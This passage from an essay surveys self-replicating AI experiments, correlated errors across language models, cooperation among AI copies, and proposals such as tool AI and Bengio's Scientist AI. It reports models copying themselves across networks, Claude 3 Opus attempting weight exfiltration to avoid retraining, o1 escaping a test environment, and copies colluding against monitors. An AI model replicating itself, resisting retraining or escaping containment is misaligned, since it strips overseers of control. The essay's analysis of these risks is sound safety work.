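|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 47 | 9 (19%) |
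| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 16 (33%) |

The 81% figure that got most of the attention doesn't measure self-replication, because Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights and installed Qwen's instead. Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The percentages also leave out refusals, and the larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs. Counting those as failures lowers its success rate from 19% to 7%.

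The copies could copy themselves again. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human involvement after the first prompt. When the researchers repeated the process with the larger Qwen model, its success rate was 9% from the first copy and 6% from the second. If each of the three steps allowed only one attempt, the full chain would succeed about once in a thousand tries. A copy that can keep trying would do much better, because in the growth model a failed attempt lowers b but doesn't end the outbreak.

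Palisade also built a simulator based on the measured speeds and success rates. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, it produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. The simulator assumes an endless supply of vulnerable machines, and Palisade calls the result an upper limit. Another twelve hours at that pace would give about 170 million copies, many more than there are suitable machines to break into.

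In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released an AI-driven worm in an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, which limited how far it could spread. In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62%. It spread at a roughly steady pace at first and slowed as it ran out of easy targets, so its growth never looked much like an exponential curve. Every machine had at least one known weakness, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall.

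In the main runs, the worm's copies used a pool of chips that the researchers supplied. A separate test of installing the language model on a captured machine succeeded in about 69% of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues also included three machines with weaknesses that became public only after the model's training ended. When given the published information about these weaknesses, the worm took full control of the machines in 41 of 67 attempts.

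In October 2026, Anthropic researchers studied whether copies could run on household devices, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion weights, spread a working model to all eight machines of a test network in four of five trials. GLM-5.2 was far too large to run on those machines, so it ran elsewhere and installed a much smaller model on them. The smaller models the researchers tried could not complete all the steps needed to spread without GLM-5.2's help.

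Most of these experiments measure whether a system can replicate when asked. There is less evidence on whether it would do so unasked. In an experiment cited by Air and colleagues, researchers trained Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. So a model can have a motive to copy itself, but producing one here took a rather elaborate set-up.

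### Would an outbreak be contained?

People who expect containment usually point first to the model's size. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly says that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new victim would be very conspicuous. He compares Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly" and says that even moderate monitoring could change the outcome. Hintze also thinks the covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect.

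Suitable hardware is also scarce, because only a small share of internet servers have the chips to run a capable model. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding such servers that an agent can reach and break into. Their agents didn't have to search because the prompt named the target.

Household devices are plentiful but slow. Anthropic estimated that a small model running on cheap television boxes would need 28 to 150 hours to set up another copy, depending on the model. A network of two million such boxes would have about the computing power of 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a trivial amount for a data center. Tom's Hardware adds that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 agent-years of work, but that work would run in parallel. If every infected device began copying at once and nothing failed, 21 doublings of 28 hours each would produce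 two million copies in about 25 days. Those assumptions are very generous, but the calculation shows that slow copying alone does not prevent an outbreak.

Detection may take longer than O'Reilly's remarks suggest. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days before a company notices an intruder, and their agents needed 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy. If removal took ten days on average, d would be 0.7, and the population would grow as long as each copy made more than 0.7 new ones a week. Even the slowest television box could make about one a week. But the ten-day figure is for ordinary intruders, many of whom try to avoid notice. A machine that suddenly receives a huge file and runs its chips at full load should attract attention sooner. A patient attacker could transfer the file slowly, but that would lower b.

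A worm also doesn't have to put a model on every machine. In Guan and colleagues' design, weak devices send their queries to a captured machine that has a suitable chip. *Personality self replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes agents that can copy even less, because their identity is a handful of text files. Such an agent can copy those files without the model's weights, but it then relies on a model run by a company that can cut it off.

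Removing the copies would require coordination across many countries and owners. Anthropic's researchers warned of agents with "no centralized point to shut off", as CBS News reported in *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*. Ordinary malware already shows how hard such a population can be to remove. Kimwolf, which ran no language model on the devices it hijacked, controlled more than two million of them at its peak.

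For now, the case for containment looks stronger, because the models that replicate reliably are too big to hide and those small enough for common devices can't yet replicate on their own. But this gap could close quickly. Anthropic projected that models with about 30 billion weights might be capable enough by the end of 2026, though it based this forecast on general progress in AI, not on a demonstration. Such models would still run slowly on cheap hardware.

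### Whether a narrow system could replicate

Some computer worms about as narrow as the Morris worm have done enormous damage. In 2017 WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, and later that year NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage. A narrow program can therefore get through the first three stages and produce copies that keep copying themselves.

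A conventional worm has more trouble surviving once people respond, because it carries a fixed list of weaknesses to exploit. Guan and colleagues point out that repairing those weaknesses has been enough to interrupt its spread. In the growth model, b falls towards zero and the worm cannot raise it again. Their AI-driven worm can look for another way in, which makes b much harder to push down. Generality helped less with the copying itself. The language model made so many mistakes when installing copies that the researchers wrote special tools for it, and with these the worm installed copies on 88% of the machines it had taken over.

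Hintze built something closer to a narrow AI that replicates. His smallest language models have at most about 1.2 million weights, and the simplest can only write out one text, a program for training another model like itself. Hintze's software runs the program, the new model writes out the text, and the cycle repeats. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies. The others contained errors, all of them fatal. These models need an environment that runs whatever they write, much as viruses need a host.

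A self-copying system can also consist only of text. Stav Cohen, Ben Nassi and Ron Bitton created one called Morris II, named after the Morris worm of 1988. As TechRadar's *Researchers create AI "worms" able to spread between systems* explains, it is a prompt that makes an AI email assistant repeat the prompt in its replies, so that it reaches the next assistant. The prompt can't do anything on its own and relies on the abilities of the systems that read it.

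Narrowness prevents a system from replicating only if its one ability doesn't help with copying and nothing around it does the copying. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, can't start a program on another computer. If someone bundled it with a worm, the package would still spread, though AlphaFold would contribute nothing to the spreading. A general model could also play a small part in a mostly narrow package. Tom's Hardware suggests that malware might use conventional code for routine work and call a model only when something unexpected happens, so most infected machines wouldn't need an expensive chip.

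## Why it matters that the copies are all alike

A population can be uniform without spreading, just as weeds can spread and remain varied. If every employer in a city bought the same AI to screen job applications, every firm would deny interviews to the same people, even though the AI had not copied itself.

The copies' similarity raises concerns no matter how fast the swarm grows. Systems that are alike may fail together, and they may cooperate with one another against outsiders. A world full of them might also be worth less than a varied one, even if they never attacked anybody. Researchers have measured shared failure in some detail, but the other two concerns still rest mostly on argument.

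### Failing together

Suppose two systems each get 10% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions. If the systems are identical and always give the same answer, both are wrong on 10%. A correlation, ρ, describes the cases in between. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. When each system errs with probability p,

P(both wrong) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

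If two systems are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong 5.5% of the time. A second opinion then catches 45% of the first system's errors, compared with 90% if the errors were independent.

Two copies of one language model don't always make the same mistakes, because developers usually have a model choose its words partly at random. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports results for Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The errors of two runs of the same model correlated at between 0.73 and 0.91, and those of two different models at between 0.37 and 0.60. A different model is therefore a better check than a second copy, but its errors are still far from independent.

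*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. The paper also simulated a job market in which twenty firms each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. If the firms' rankings were independent, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, around 20% got none.

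A vote among models doesn't remove errors that most of them share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but correct models were often outvoted.

The problem is more serious when AI systems check other AI systems. Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, and some keep only the judgements on which several models agree. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how many independent judges a panel of n correlated judges is worth:

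effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five freely available models, each prompted in two ways, served as a panel of ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the panel worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and the panel was worth 1.4 judges. By the same formula, a panel with that correlation could never be worth more than 1.8 judges, however many it had. Hossain and colleagues caution that the equivalent number of judges measures independent evidence and doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be.

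Some questions are hard enough that even systems with nothing in common would tend to miss them. Hossain and colleagues tried to allow for this by using the weaker models' errors as a measure of difficulty. The correlation among the leading models barely changed on one set of questions and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. Difficulty measured this way therefore explains little of the overlap, and the study did not identify what explains the rest.

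People also share errors, but apparently fewer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average over 568 questions, whereas the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. But two leading models can have quite different weaknesses, at least on some kinds of work. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the deviation scores of Claude and Gemini correlated at only 0.12 across 62 tasks, while the correlations among a cluster of other models averaged 0.90.

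The average correlation between pairs of systems doesn't determine how often all of them fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found 17, about 5%, that every model got wrong. That was more than twice as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. Chen attributes this to a common shock, meaning that some fraction of questions are hard for every model, and adding more models cannot push the rate of total failure below that fraction. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems. The format of the test also mattered a great deal. Of 79 science questions, there were ten that no model answered correctly when the models had to write their own answers, and none when they could choose from a list.

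Models also give similar answers to questions that have no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models' answers to open-ended requests and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 71% to 82%. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models compared it to a river.

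*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that answers to the same request will look alike on this measure regardless. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8, the level the earlier study treated as a sign of convergence. Nobody had measured how similar people's answers would be. But when Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers still mentioned a river. They also found that changing the prompt could make the answers more varied, so some of the sameness is a default that users can change.

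These studies all use quizzes, forecasts and short pieces of writing, and none measures how often different AIs would fail in the same dangerous way. But they give a reason to doubt that AIs are independent just because different companies made them. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) adds that shared failure is hard to notice because it looks just like agreement to a human supervisor.

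### Cooperation among copies

Human organisations have trouble growing because their members want different things. In a talk at a workshop in San Diego in December 2025, the researcher Beren Millidge illustrated this with an Egyptian pharaoh. To conquer more land, the pharaoh must appoint a general, who may decide to become pharaoh himself, and then officials, who may keep the taxes. An AI could send a copy of itself instead. The copy would want what the original wants, and the two could communicate far more fully than people can. Millidge thinks this could remove one of the main limits on the size of empires.

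The argument assumes that AIs with the same design share an aim, but whether they do depends on how the aim is worded. Two AIs that both want more paperclips to exist have nothing to fight about, but if each wants to own the most paperclips, they are rivals even though their programs are identical. Two copies of a general language model may likewise work for opposite sides in a lawsuit. Copies are natural allies only if their final goal refers to the state of the world and not to the particular copy that holds it.

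Another argument for cooperation between copies does not assume that they share a goal. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. Suppose both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they betray each other, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. Each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does. But two exact copies with the same information will choose alike, so they can only get 3 each or 1 each. Some decision theorists conclude that each copy should cooperate. Others reply that one copy's choice does not cause the other's, so each still has reason to betray. The argument is also weaker when the copies' situations differ, for example if one is guarding the other.

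Copies may also diverge over time. Millidge writes that a probe sent to a distant galaxy could exchange only a few messages with its maker over billions of years. The maker might prefer not to send it if its values were likely to change on the way. He compares a copy that starts reproducing for its own benefit to a cancer cell, which shares nearly all of its genes with the body it harms.

Cooperation among copies is dangerous to outsiders only if the copies share a goal that conflicts with the outsiders' interests. A thousand copies of a harmless system could cooperate perfectly and remain harmless. But if the shared goal is harmful, relying on some copies to report the others would be a mistake, because the copies doing the monitoring would have the same goal and the same blind spots.

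### What a uniform world might lose

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes how the future could go badly even without an attack. Bostrom imagined minds that can hand over parts of their thinking to specialised modules. If this makes them more productive, those who do it outcompete those who don't, until the economy is advanced but nobody in it is conscious. In a milder version, the workers remain conscious but have given up play, humour, love and art, because these no longer help anyone compete. Bostrom thought that preventing this might take a single worldwide authority able to change which ways of life succeed.

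*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson, reaches a similarly bleak conclusion about space colonization. Settlers who use most of the resources they find to launch the next ships reach new places first, and their descendants do the same. After many rounds, the settlers at the frontier are those who devote nearly everything to moving on, whatever the first settlers cared about, and they may leave little behind except used-up resources.

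Neither argument is strictly about uniformity. Bostrom's unconscious economy could contain an enormous variety of intricate machines, and he would still consider it worthless because nobody in it can enjoy or suffer anything. A world filled with copies of one happy and curious person would be monotonous but hardly worthless. How much value it would lose through repetition is an ethical question. Someone who adds up welfare would count every copy in full, while someone who thinks an exact repetition adds nothing would count a trillion identical lives as little more than one.

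Millidge doubts that fierce competition leads to uniformity. Plankton all live in much the same water and compete intensely for light, yet no super-plankton has replaced the rest. One of his reasons is that an organism that uses energy for one ability has less for others. The most important is frequency-dependent selection, which means that the more common a type becomes, the more its rivals gain by specialising against it. He also thinks kindness and fairness arose through competition, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. He expects competition to have this effect only where many agents have roughly equal power, so his argument gives no reason to expect kindness or fairness from a single dominant AI.

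However, diversity among AIs need not include anything people value. A commenter on the transcript of Millidge's talk accepted that machines might develop trust, reputation and alliances, but saw no reason to think these would extend to humans. The commenter wrote that corporations also have reputations and make agreements, but a world containing only corporations would be dead.

### Whether selection favours AIs that spread

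Bostrom and Hanson both describe selection, in which whatever reproduces most takes over. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, applied the idea to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). According to Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, his argument starts from three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin:

1. Individuals in a population differ.
2. Their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce.
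3. Offspring tend to inherit these differences.

AI systems meet all three conditions for natural selection. There are many of them, some do better than others, and developers carry successful features over into later versions. Hendrycks concluded that selection would favour AIs that protect themselves and seek resources and power, because it has usually favoured selfishness in living things.

Boudry and Friederich accept the conditions but reject the conclusion, because dogs meet the conditions too. Breeders have selected many dogs for gentleness and obedience, and a dog that attacks people usually leaves no puppies. The traits that evolve depend on who does the selecting, so as long as people decide which AIs to build, release and withdraw, AI is closer to a domesticated animal than to a wild one. Engineers also redesign systems in large jumps and borrow features from rivals, whereas wild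 evolution mostly works by small changes within a line of descent. They don't claim that domestication makes AI safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies may want aggressive AIs.

A clever AI might see which trait its developers are selecting for and pretend to have it. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would already have to be selfish to do this, so deception can't explain how selfishness evolved. Their answer seems right as a reply to Hendrycks, but it doesn't address instrumental convergence, which they set aside at the start of their paper. An AI with no selfish final goal might still deceive its developers because being replaced would interfere with whatever goal it has.

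They also concede that if AIs began to copy themselves without human supervision, the AIs would have gone feral, and selection could then favour the traits that Hendrycks fears. The experiments on self-replication show that some models can already copy themselves under easy conditions, so people have to maintain their control over AI reproduction.

Selection also needs variation, and a swarm of perfect copies has none. Boudry and Friederich describe most computer viruses as a marginal case of evolution because they multiply but do not mutate. Random copying errors might not supply useful variation, since every one in Hintze's experiment was fatal. AIs that deliberately modified their copies could supply much more, but they would then be steering their own evolution rather than undergoing blind selection. So exact sameness gives some protection against a harmless swarm evolving into a harmful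 one, but no protection if the original was harmful.

### One design or a hundred

Identical copies are easier to inspect and repair, because what inspectors learn from one applies to all of them, and so does any fix. In March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes that involved the same flight-control software. Every aircraft of the type had the flaw, but it did not cause them all to crash at once, so there was time to correct it across the fleet. A flaw in an AI design might give less warning, because a single event could trigger it in every copy on the same day.

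A simple example shows what is at stake. A country needs 100 AI systems, and any design has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw. It can use one design for all 100 or commission 100 designs whose flaws are independent. With a single design, the chance that any system is flawed is 1%, but in that case they all are. With independent designs, the chance that at least one is flawed is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

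and the chance that all of them are is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or one in 10²⁰⁰, which is practically impossible.

Real designs would fall in between, since their makers use similar data and methods. Suppose half of the 1% risk comes from a shock that affects every design, and the other half is independent for each design.

| Arrangement | At least one system flawed | All systems flawed | Average number flawed |
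|---|---|---|---|
| One shared design | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| 100 designs, half the risk shared | about 40% | about 0.5% | 1 |
| 100 independent designs | about 63% | practically 0 | 1 |

The average number of flawed systems is the same in every row, but with diverse designs a few flawed systems are likely and a great many are unlikely. The better choice therefore depends on whether one failure is enough for catastrophe. One shared design is much safer if a single flawed system could release a deadly virus, while independent designs are safer if the danger is that every hospital loses its diagnostic system on the same day.

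For dangers in between, the better choice depends on how many flawed systems a catastrophe would take. The chance that at least four of the 100 independent designs are flawed is 1.8%, still higher than the 1% chance that a shared design is flawed. The chance that at least five are flawed is only 0.34%, so independent designs are the better choice if catastrophe would take five or more.

Inspection strengthens the case for using a single design. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a flaw, and the country can carry out only one thorough inspection, which finds and removes a flaw nine times out of ten. If all the systems share a design, the inspection cuts the chance of a flaw from 1% to 0.1%. If there are 100 designs, the inspection covers only one of them, and the chance that at least one is flawed stays at about 63%.

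### A diverse population as a safeguard

Researchers at King's College London and elsewhere have argued for the opposite policy, a mixture of AIs that keep one another in check. Their 2025 preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues), starts from results by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing about the limits of proof and computation, and concludes that nobody can guarantee that a sufficiently general AI will behave as intended. Instead of trying to perfect one system, the researchers would encourage many AIs with different and partly conflicting goals, so that those closest to human interests can band together against the rest. *PNAS Nexus* published the final version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, in April 2026.

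Turing's result, the mathematical step in the argument, rules out only a general method for predicting the behaviour of every possible program. It might still be possible to show that a particular program is safe, and the result doesn't measure how likely a given AI is to do harm. But the case for diversity depends only on the weaker claim that any design may have a flaw its makers miss, which few people would deny.

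Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues argue for diversity on the grounds that the probability of all the agents turning harmful falls exponentially as their number grows, provided their objectives are unrelated. This is the bottom row of the table. The argument assumes that the agents fail independently, which the studies of shared error give good reason to doubt, and different objectives don't guarantee different flaws. If one company's model plays both an environmentalist and an economist, a flaw in the model may affect both. When a single cause can make every agent fail, adding agents lowers the chance that they all fail only up to a point.

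The formula also covers only the case where every agent fails, but for some dangers a single failure is enough. A diverse population is more likely to contain a harmful AI, so for these dangers diversity helps only if the sound systems stop the flawed ones in time. In the example, on average one of the 100 independent systems is flawed, so the sound ones would need to stop about 99% of flawed systems to bring the risk down to the 1% of a single shared design. That comparison assumes that nobody could stop the shared design if it failed. If people sometimes could, the sound systems would have to stop an even larger share of the flawed ones.

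The King's College experiments don't show anything close to that. The researchers had language models debate ethically provocative questions, such as how to stop the exploitation of nature even if this required radical changes to human civilisation. Other participants, both human and AI, tried to push them towards extreme positions. According to King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude were hard to sway, which would also make them harder to correct if they were wrong. Open models changed their positions more easily and produced a wider range of views.

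Changing an AI's stated opinion in a debate is very different from stopping one that is breaking into a laboratory's computers. And if AIs are open to influence, a harmful agent could win over the others.

Getting real variety may also mean accepting weaker systems. Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation between the errors of leading models and those of freely available ones was only 0.07. Adding five of the weaker models to six leading ones roughly doubled the independent evidence, from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the vote of the three leading models from different companies.

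## Limiting what a system is able to do

An AI that can't write software or plan over many steps can't start a swarm, whatever its goal is. Several proposals for safe AI therefore limit what a system can do instead of trying to give it good values. Some restrict the subjects it can handle. Others let it know about everything but leave out the ability to act on that knowledge.

The best evidence that a system can be powerful under such limits comes from protein-structure prediction. Working out the shape of one protein by experiment can take months or years, and by 2022 laboratories worldwide had published fewer than 200,000 structures in more than sixty years of work. That summer Google DeepMind released AlphaFold's predictions for over 200 million proteins. AlphaFold didn't need the ability to order chemicals or send email to make them. Two of its creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper,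 shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Proteins suit this approach unusually well because the researchers had a precise question, a large collection of solved examples and an agreed way to score answers. Most valuable work lacks these. There is no comparable database of well-run hospitals, for example, so anyone who wants AI to help run one needs a system with broader abilities.

### Tools that advise

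In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed keeping even a very general AI in what he called tool mode. He was criticising a research group that assumed advanced AI would be an agent, whereas he thought advanced AI could work more like Google Maps.

Karnofsky distinguishes between a tool, which calculates which action would do best on some measure, given the data it has, and explains the result to the user, and an agent, which makes the same calculation but then carries out the action. Google Maps works as a tool. It scores many possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore it. In most software, calculating and acting are separate steps, so programmers can include the first without the second. Deceiving people would serve no purpose for such a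 tool, because it isn't designed to bring about any outcome.

Karnofsky distinguished a tool from the older idea of an "oracle", an AI that has goals of its own and that people try to keep confined. One objection was that a tool would have to gather data to score its options well, and that gathering data is an action. He replied that it could work with the data it had and report what else would be worth collecting. Another objection was that an AI that improves itself must become an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop.

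Planning is a harder problem for the proposal. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post, describes asking a tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources its controller has. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be more capable than any of the others, so the best plan could be to put the AI in charge. The tool doesn't need a goal of gaining control to suggest this, since an ordinary search for effective plans could find it. The controller can still refuse, but would then have to choose a plan that the tool ranks lower.

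Refusing a plan also requires understanding it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a tool's summary might leave out a drawback people would care about. A driver can judge a route at a glance, but hardly anyone could check a thousand-step plan for building a chip factory. The omission could be accidental, so Karnofsky's good reason to expect no deliberate deception doesn't rule it out. People also check a tool's work less as they come to trust it.

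### The argument that agents outperform tools

Gwern's main objection is that people will not stick to tools, because agents will be both more useful and more intelligent.

The argument about usefulness starts from the time that human approval takes. Suppose an AI needs five minutes to prepare a decision and a person needs five minutes to approve it. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, it needs only three seconds, but each decision still takes just over five minutes. A rival that drops the approval step now decides about a hundred times as fast. In general, if the person accounts for a fraction h of the original time and the AI becomes s times faster, then

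overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

This is Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing. When h is one half, the whole process can run at most twice as fast as before, however fast the AI gets.

Approval may not improve the decisions either. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first the players added a great deal by choosing among the moves the programs suggested. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, players increasingly won by exploiting their opponents' human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square.

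Gwern argues that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions. The agent should often be better, because it can choose which data to collect and how long to work on each problem. For example, a medical trial that adjusts to its results as they arrive can often reach an answer with a fraction of the patients that a fixed design needs.

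The observation about the best agent shows that agents have an advantage over tools, but not how large it is. It also assumes, as Gwern acknowledges, that the agent has learned when not to act. And Gwern uses "action" very broadly, to include even attention, a technique that lets a neural network concentrate its computation on the most relevant parts of its input. AlphaFold relies heavily on attention and remains harmless. Directing computation within a network is very different from deciding what to do in a laboratory. Language models also acquired much of their knowledge by predicting fixed text, before anyone rewarded them for completing tasks. A very capable tool therefore seems possible.

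Gwern has been right so far about what people would choose to build. AI companies now compete to sell agents, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, attributes this to customer demand. It adds that training AIs to solve harder problems tends to make them behave more like agents, even when nobody asks for this. In one case, OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

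Karnofsky had considered the possibility that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore any theory of how to build agents safely, so security measures would have to stop people from launching them. That is a fair reply to the group he was criticising, but it also means that tool AI could survive competition from agents only if those measures were enforced.

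### Many services in place of one agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, was less worried about competition. He distinguished tactical decisions from strategic ones. A missile or a trading program has to react in a fraction of a second, so its owner has a strong reason to remove the human from the decision. A government deciding where to build a dam loses little by taking another week, and a mistake would be very expensive. Drexler therefore saw little competitive pressure to let machines make the most consequential decisions.

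Drexler's alternative to a single powerful agent was comprehensive AI services. Together, these services could do any task people want automated, but each would have a bounded job. His standard example is a translation service, which could be far better than any human translator and might need broad knowledge of history, law and cookery. Its job would still be only to translate the text it was given. A service with a bounded job can therefore have wide knowledge, which makes Drexler's services broader than AlphaFold.

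One of the services would develop new services. The collection could then be as general as any agent, because it could produce a system for whatever task came up. AI research could also speed up without any one system rewriting itself. Harder jobs would go to groups of services. To design an aircraft, for example, one service might propose shapes while others simulated the airflow, estimated the cost or predicted what passengers would dislike. Engineers would decide which designs to pursue.

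One objection is that enough services might together form an agent. A short program can connect three services in a loop: one proposes the next step towards a goal, another carries it out, and a third reports what happened. The combined system chooses and carries out actions over many steps, even though no single service does. Today's AI agents, which are language models running in a harness, work in much the same way.

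Drexler replied that a system made of many parts need not pursue a single goal. Developers can control what information and resources pass between parts, and he thought that collusion between separate systems would be fragile and easy to disrupt. His argument is more convincing if the systems are independent, but a dozen services built on one company's model would probably share many of its flaws, as the studies of correlated errors suggest. Drexler also wrote that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour needed further study, and he warned that the services could help people build dangerous agents.

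Still, someone has to write the program that connects the services, and an inspector can look for it. It is harder to tell whether the people reviewing a system's output are making real choices. An engineer who rejects half of the proposed designs is in control, but when an official approves four hundred recommendations in one morning, the review mostly adds delay.

### Three properties that are dangerous together

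*Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by Anthony Aguirre, proposes a limit that would allow most single-purpose AI systems. Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. The essay identifies three properties: autonomy (how far a system acts without human direction), generality (the range of tasks it can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). Aguirre thinks people could keep control of systems with high levels of one or two of these properties, but should not build systems with high levels of all three.

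| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | High |
| Self-driving car | High | Low | High at driving |
| Chatbot that only answers questions | Low | High | High |
| AI that could run a company alone | High | High | High |

Only the last of these systems would be off limits. Aguirre argues that governments should enforce the limit, because a company that respected it voluntarily could lose customers to one that didn't.

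All three properties come in degrees, so any line would be somewhat arbitrary. They also differ in how easily someone could add them later. A programmer can give a chatbot a good deal of autonomy in an afternoon by adding a harness, but making AlphaFold general would take a new system and an enormous amount of training. A ban on combining all three would therefore be much easier to evade starting from a general chatbot than from a narrow predictor.

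### A system that only estimates what is true

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, wants to build a general AI that is safe because it pursues nothing. He and his colleagues proposed this "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). That June he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop it. In TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, he said people do not need agents to get the benefits of AI. According to LawZero, agency depends on having ways to act, being directed towards goals, and being intelligent. A Scientist AI would be as intelligent as possible, with very few ways to act and very little direction towards goals.

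Bengio thinks ordinary training can produce goals that nobody intended. Language models learn to imitate people, who want things, and developers then reward the models for answers people approve of. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a different process, which starts by relabelling the training data. If a blogger writes that a certain berry is edible, the system records as fact only that the blogger wrote this on a certain date. That the berry is edible is a separate claim, and the system has to estimate how likely it is to be true. The system likewise treats a letter in which somebody begs for his life as evidence about the writer rather than as an example of how to talk.

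The system's central part, the Predictor, gives a probability for any statement that is either true or false. For harder questions, another part proposes intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates how likely each is. People can read these statements to see how the system reached its answer.

The most important rule is that training must never reward the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. Forecasts can change the world. For example, a prediction that a bank will fail can lead its customers to withdraw their money. If developers kept the version whose forecasts came true most often in use, they might select one that makes its forecasts come true. Bengio and colleagues therefore train on a fixed set of data and forbid developers to choose between versions based on how their forecasts turned out after release. The Predictor can still estimate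 the effects of its own answers, but training gives it no incentive to cause one effect over another.

Before the system releases an answer, a separate guardrail asks the Predictor how likely some specified harm would be if it released the answer (p₁) and if it withheld it (p₀). It then compares the two on a logarithmic scale:

increase in risk = ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀))

The guardrail withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set limit. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2% scores about 0.70, and one that raises it from 0.01% to 0.02% scores about 0.69, although the second adds only a hundredth as much risk. With a limit of 0.5, the guardrail would withhold both, so the rule is strict about answers that make rare disasters more likely.

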